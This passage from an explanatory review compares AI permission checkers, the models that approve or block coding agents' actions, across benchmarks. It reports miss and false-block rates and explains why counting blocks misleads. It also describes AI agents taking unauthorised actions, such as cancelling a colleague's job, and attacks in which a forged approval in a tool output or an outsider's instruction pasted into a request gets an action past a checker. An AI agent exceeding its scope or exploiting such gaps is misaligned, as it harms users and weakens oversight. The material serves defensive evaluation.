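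| Configuration | Forbidden operations allowed (of 80) | Permitted operations allowed (of 80) | No usable decision (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

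Two configurations made no mistakes, and both used fairly small models that anyone can download. Qwen3Guard allowed nearly everything because it checks for harmful content, and a forbidden refund doesn't contain any.

The written scenarios were also too easy to separate the best checkers, which had perfect scores. Jing and colleagues therefore added 1,215 test requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems that evaluate formal access policies, and used the systems' decisions as the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1% of these requests. It made ten wrong denials and one wrong approval, which let a user view a folder because the user owned a document inside it. Safeguard was right on 84.2%, and most of its errors came from denying 174 of the 767 permitted requests. Qwen3.5-9B was right on 69.4% and approved more than half of the forbidden requests.

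In each of these tests, the model is given the policy and the relevant evidence and makes a single decision. A checker in a coding session has to find that evidence in a long history of messages and commands, which may not contain it.

### Why the number of blocks can mislead

Jing and colleagues also varied the form of the answer. In one arrangement, Qwen3.5-9B had to list the policy's requirements and the supporting evidence in a structured format. No forbidden operation went ahead, but the model correctly denied only 22 of the 80. For the other 58, it produced an answer that the software could not read, so the software blocked the operation by default. Unreadable answers also stopped 67 of the 80 permitted operations, and the model failed to approve three others, so only 10 went ahead.

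The researchers then forced the model to use the correct format without changing its instructions. Again, no forbidden operations went ahead, but 71 permitted ones did. The two arrangements would have looked equally good if the researchers had counted only the forbidden operations stopped.

The apparent success of Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code had a similar cause. Blocking an action when the checker fails is a sensible default, but such blocks don't measure the model's judgement or give the developer a useful reason. Evaluators therefore need to record failed reviews separately from denials and test each checker on actions it should allow.

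An improved total can hide new errors. The corrected format allowed 13 more permitted requests than an arrangement that asked only for a decision, but it blocked two that had previously gone through. One was a $75 refund under a delegation that allowed refunds of up to $100.

Adding a second checker can also block many legitimate requests while preventing few wrong approvals. When Jing and colleagues required both Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard to approve each formal policy request, this eliminated the one wrong approval but also 171 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often forbidden requests occur and how much harm one could do.

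The number of tasks an agent completes has a different weakness, because a completed task shows only that the defence allowed the call the task needed (*Ajar*, 2026). The defence might also have allowed every wrong version of that call, such as the same payment to a different person.

### Applying authority and guessing it

Two small models made no mistakes on AuthorizationPairs, while checkers in leading products approved most of the unauthorised actions in AmPermBench. The main difference between the benchmarks is that AuthorizationPairs gives the model the policy and the evidence, whereas most of the labels in AmPermBench depend on limits that nobody had stated.

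The scope statements are the best evidence for this explanation, because Yang and colleagues changed only the request and kept the actions and checkers the same. Their results indicate that current models can often apply stated authority well. A model cannot reliably work out authority that its user has not stated, and a stronger model has no more access to the missing rule.

A checker could be cautious when rules are missing. Auto mode's instructions already do this by treating the agent's own choices as unauthorised. But in AmPermBench, the agent has to choose the target even when it acts correctly. "Cancel my stale job" does not identify a job, so a checker that applied the instructions strictly would block the correct cancellation along with the wrong one. This may help explain why the checkers had high false-block rates and still missed many unauthorised actions.

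Whether every miss was an error is also debatable. Of the three senses of "authorised", the reference answers come closest to what the user wanted, but the checker was given only what the user had said. If a user asks an agent to delete "the stale jobs", approving the deletion of a colleague's job does not contradict the request, though most users would still regard it as a serious mistake.

The checker could instead ask the user which jobs to include. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the scope is unclear, but did not measure how often a checker would need to ask. A precise answer might also reduce the need for a model's judgement. If the user limited the task to their own jobs in one environment, for example, ordinary software could enforce that limit as a grant, provided it had reliable records of who owns each job.

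For the date test, a developer could add "don't push anything" to the request. That would give the checker a clear reason to block the push in run B.

### Attacks on the checker's evidence

These results do not establish how well checkers resist deliberate deception. AmPermBench contains no attacks. Yang and colleagues included 244 prompt injection cases for each product, but every unauthorised action in the study came from the harmless operations requests. The injection tasks therefore produced no unauthorised actions for a checker to miss, so the miss rate was undefined. They yielded only false-block rates, of about 12% for Claude Code, 0.7% for Codex and 13% for Qwen Code.

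To measure how often a checker misses unauthorised actions under attack, researchers have to give it such actions even when the agent would not propose them. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with artificial cases. Their results are more informative about the checkers than the 720 failed attacks on Claude, but neither organisation used the explicit scope statements that helped so much in the study by Yang and colleagues.

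In AuthorizationPairs, Jing and colleagues changed the scope, status or issuer of a permission and sometimes added irrelevant evidence, but they describe no cases with forged evidence. A model that correctly rejects a withdrawn approval might still accept a false message saying that the manager has renewed it.

Prompt injection matters most for checkers that read tool outputs. Yang and colleagues found that outputs help a checker identify what a command will affect, but none of the outputs they tested contained injected text. An attacker who can write to the source of an output could add a false owner or a false approval. Claude Code avoids much of this risk by withholding tool outputs from its checker, but it misses more unauthorised cancellations as a result. A harness could perhaps give the checker only verified details, such as an owner's name from a trusted database, but Yang and colleagues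 did not test this.

The user's messages can also contain an outsider's words. In its tests, *Ajar* made the agent propose each call by putting an instruction in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's messages. When *Ajar* moved the instruction to the user's input, auto mode allowed every call presented to it. A checker should follow the user's instructions, but if a developer pastes the text of issue 412 into a request, the outsider's instruction to push may carry the same authority as the developer's own.
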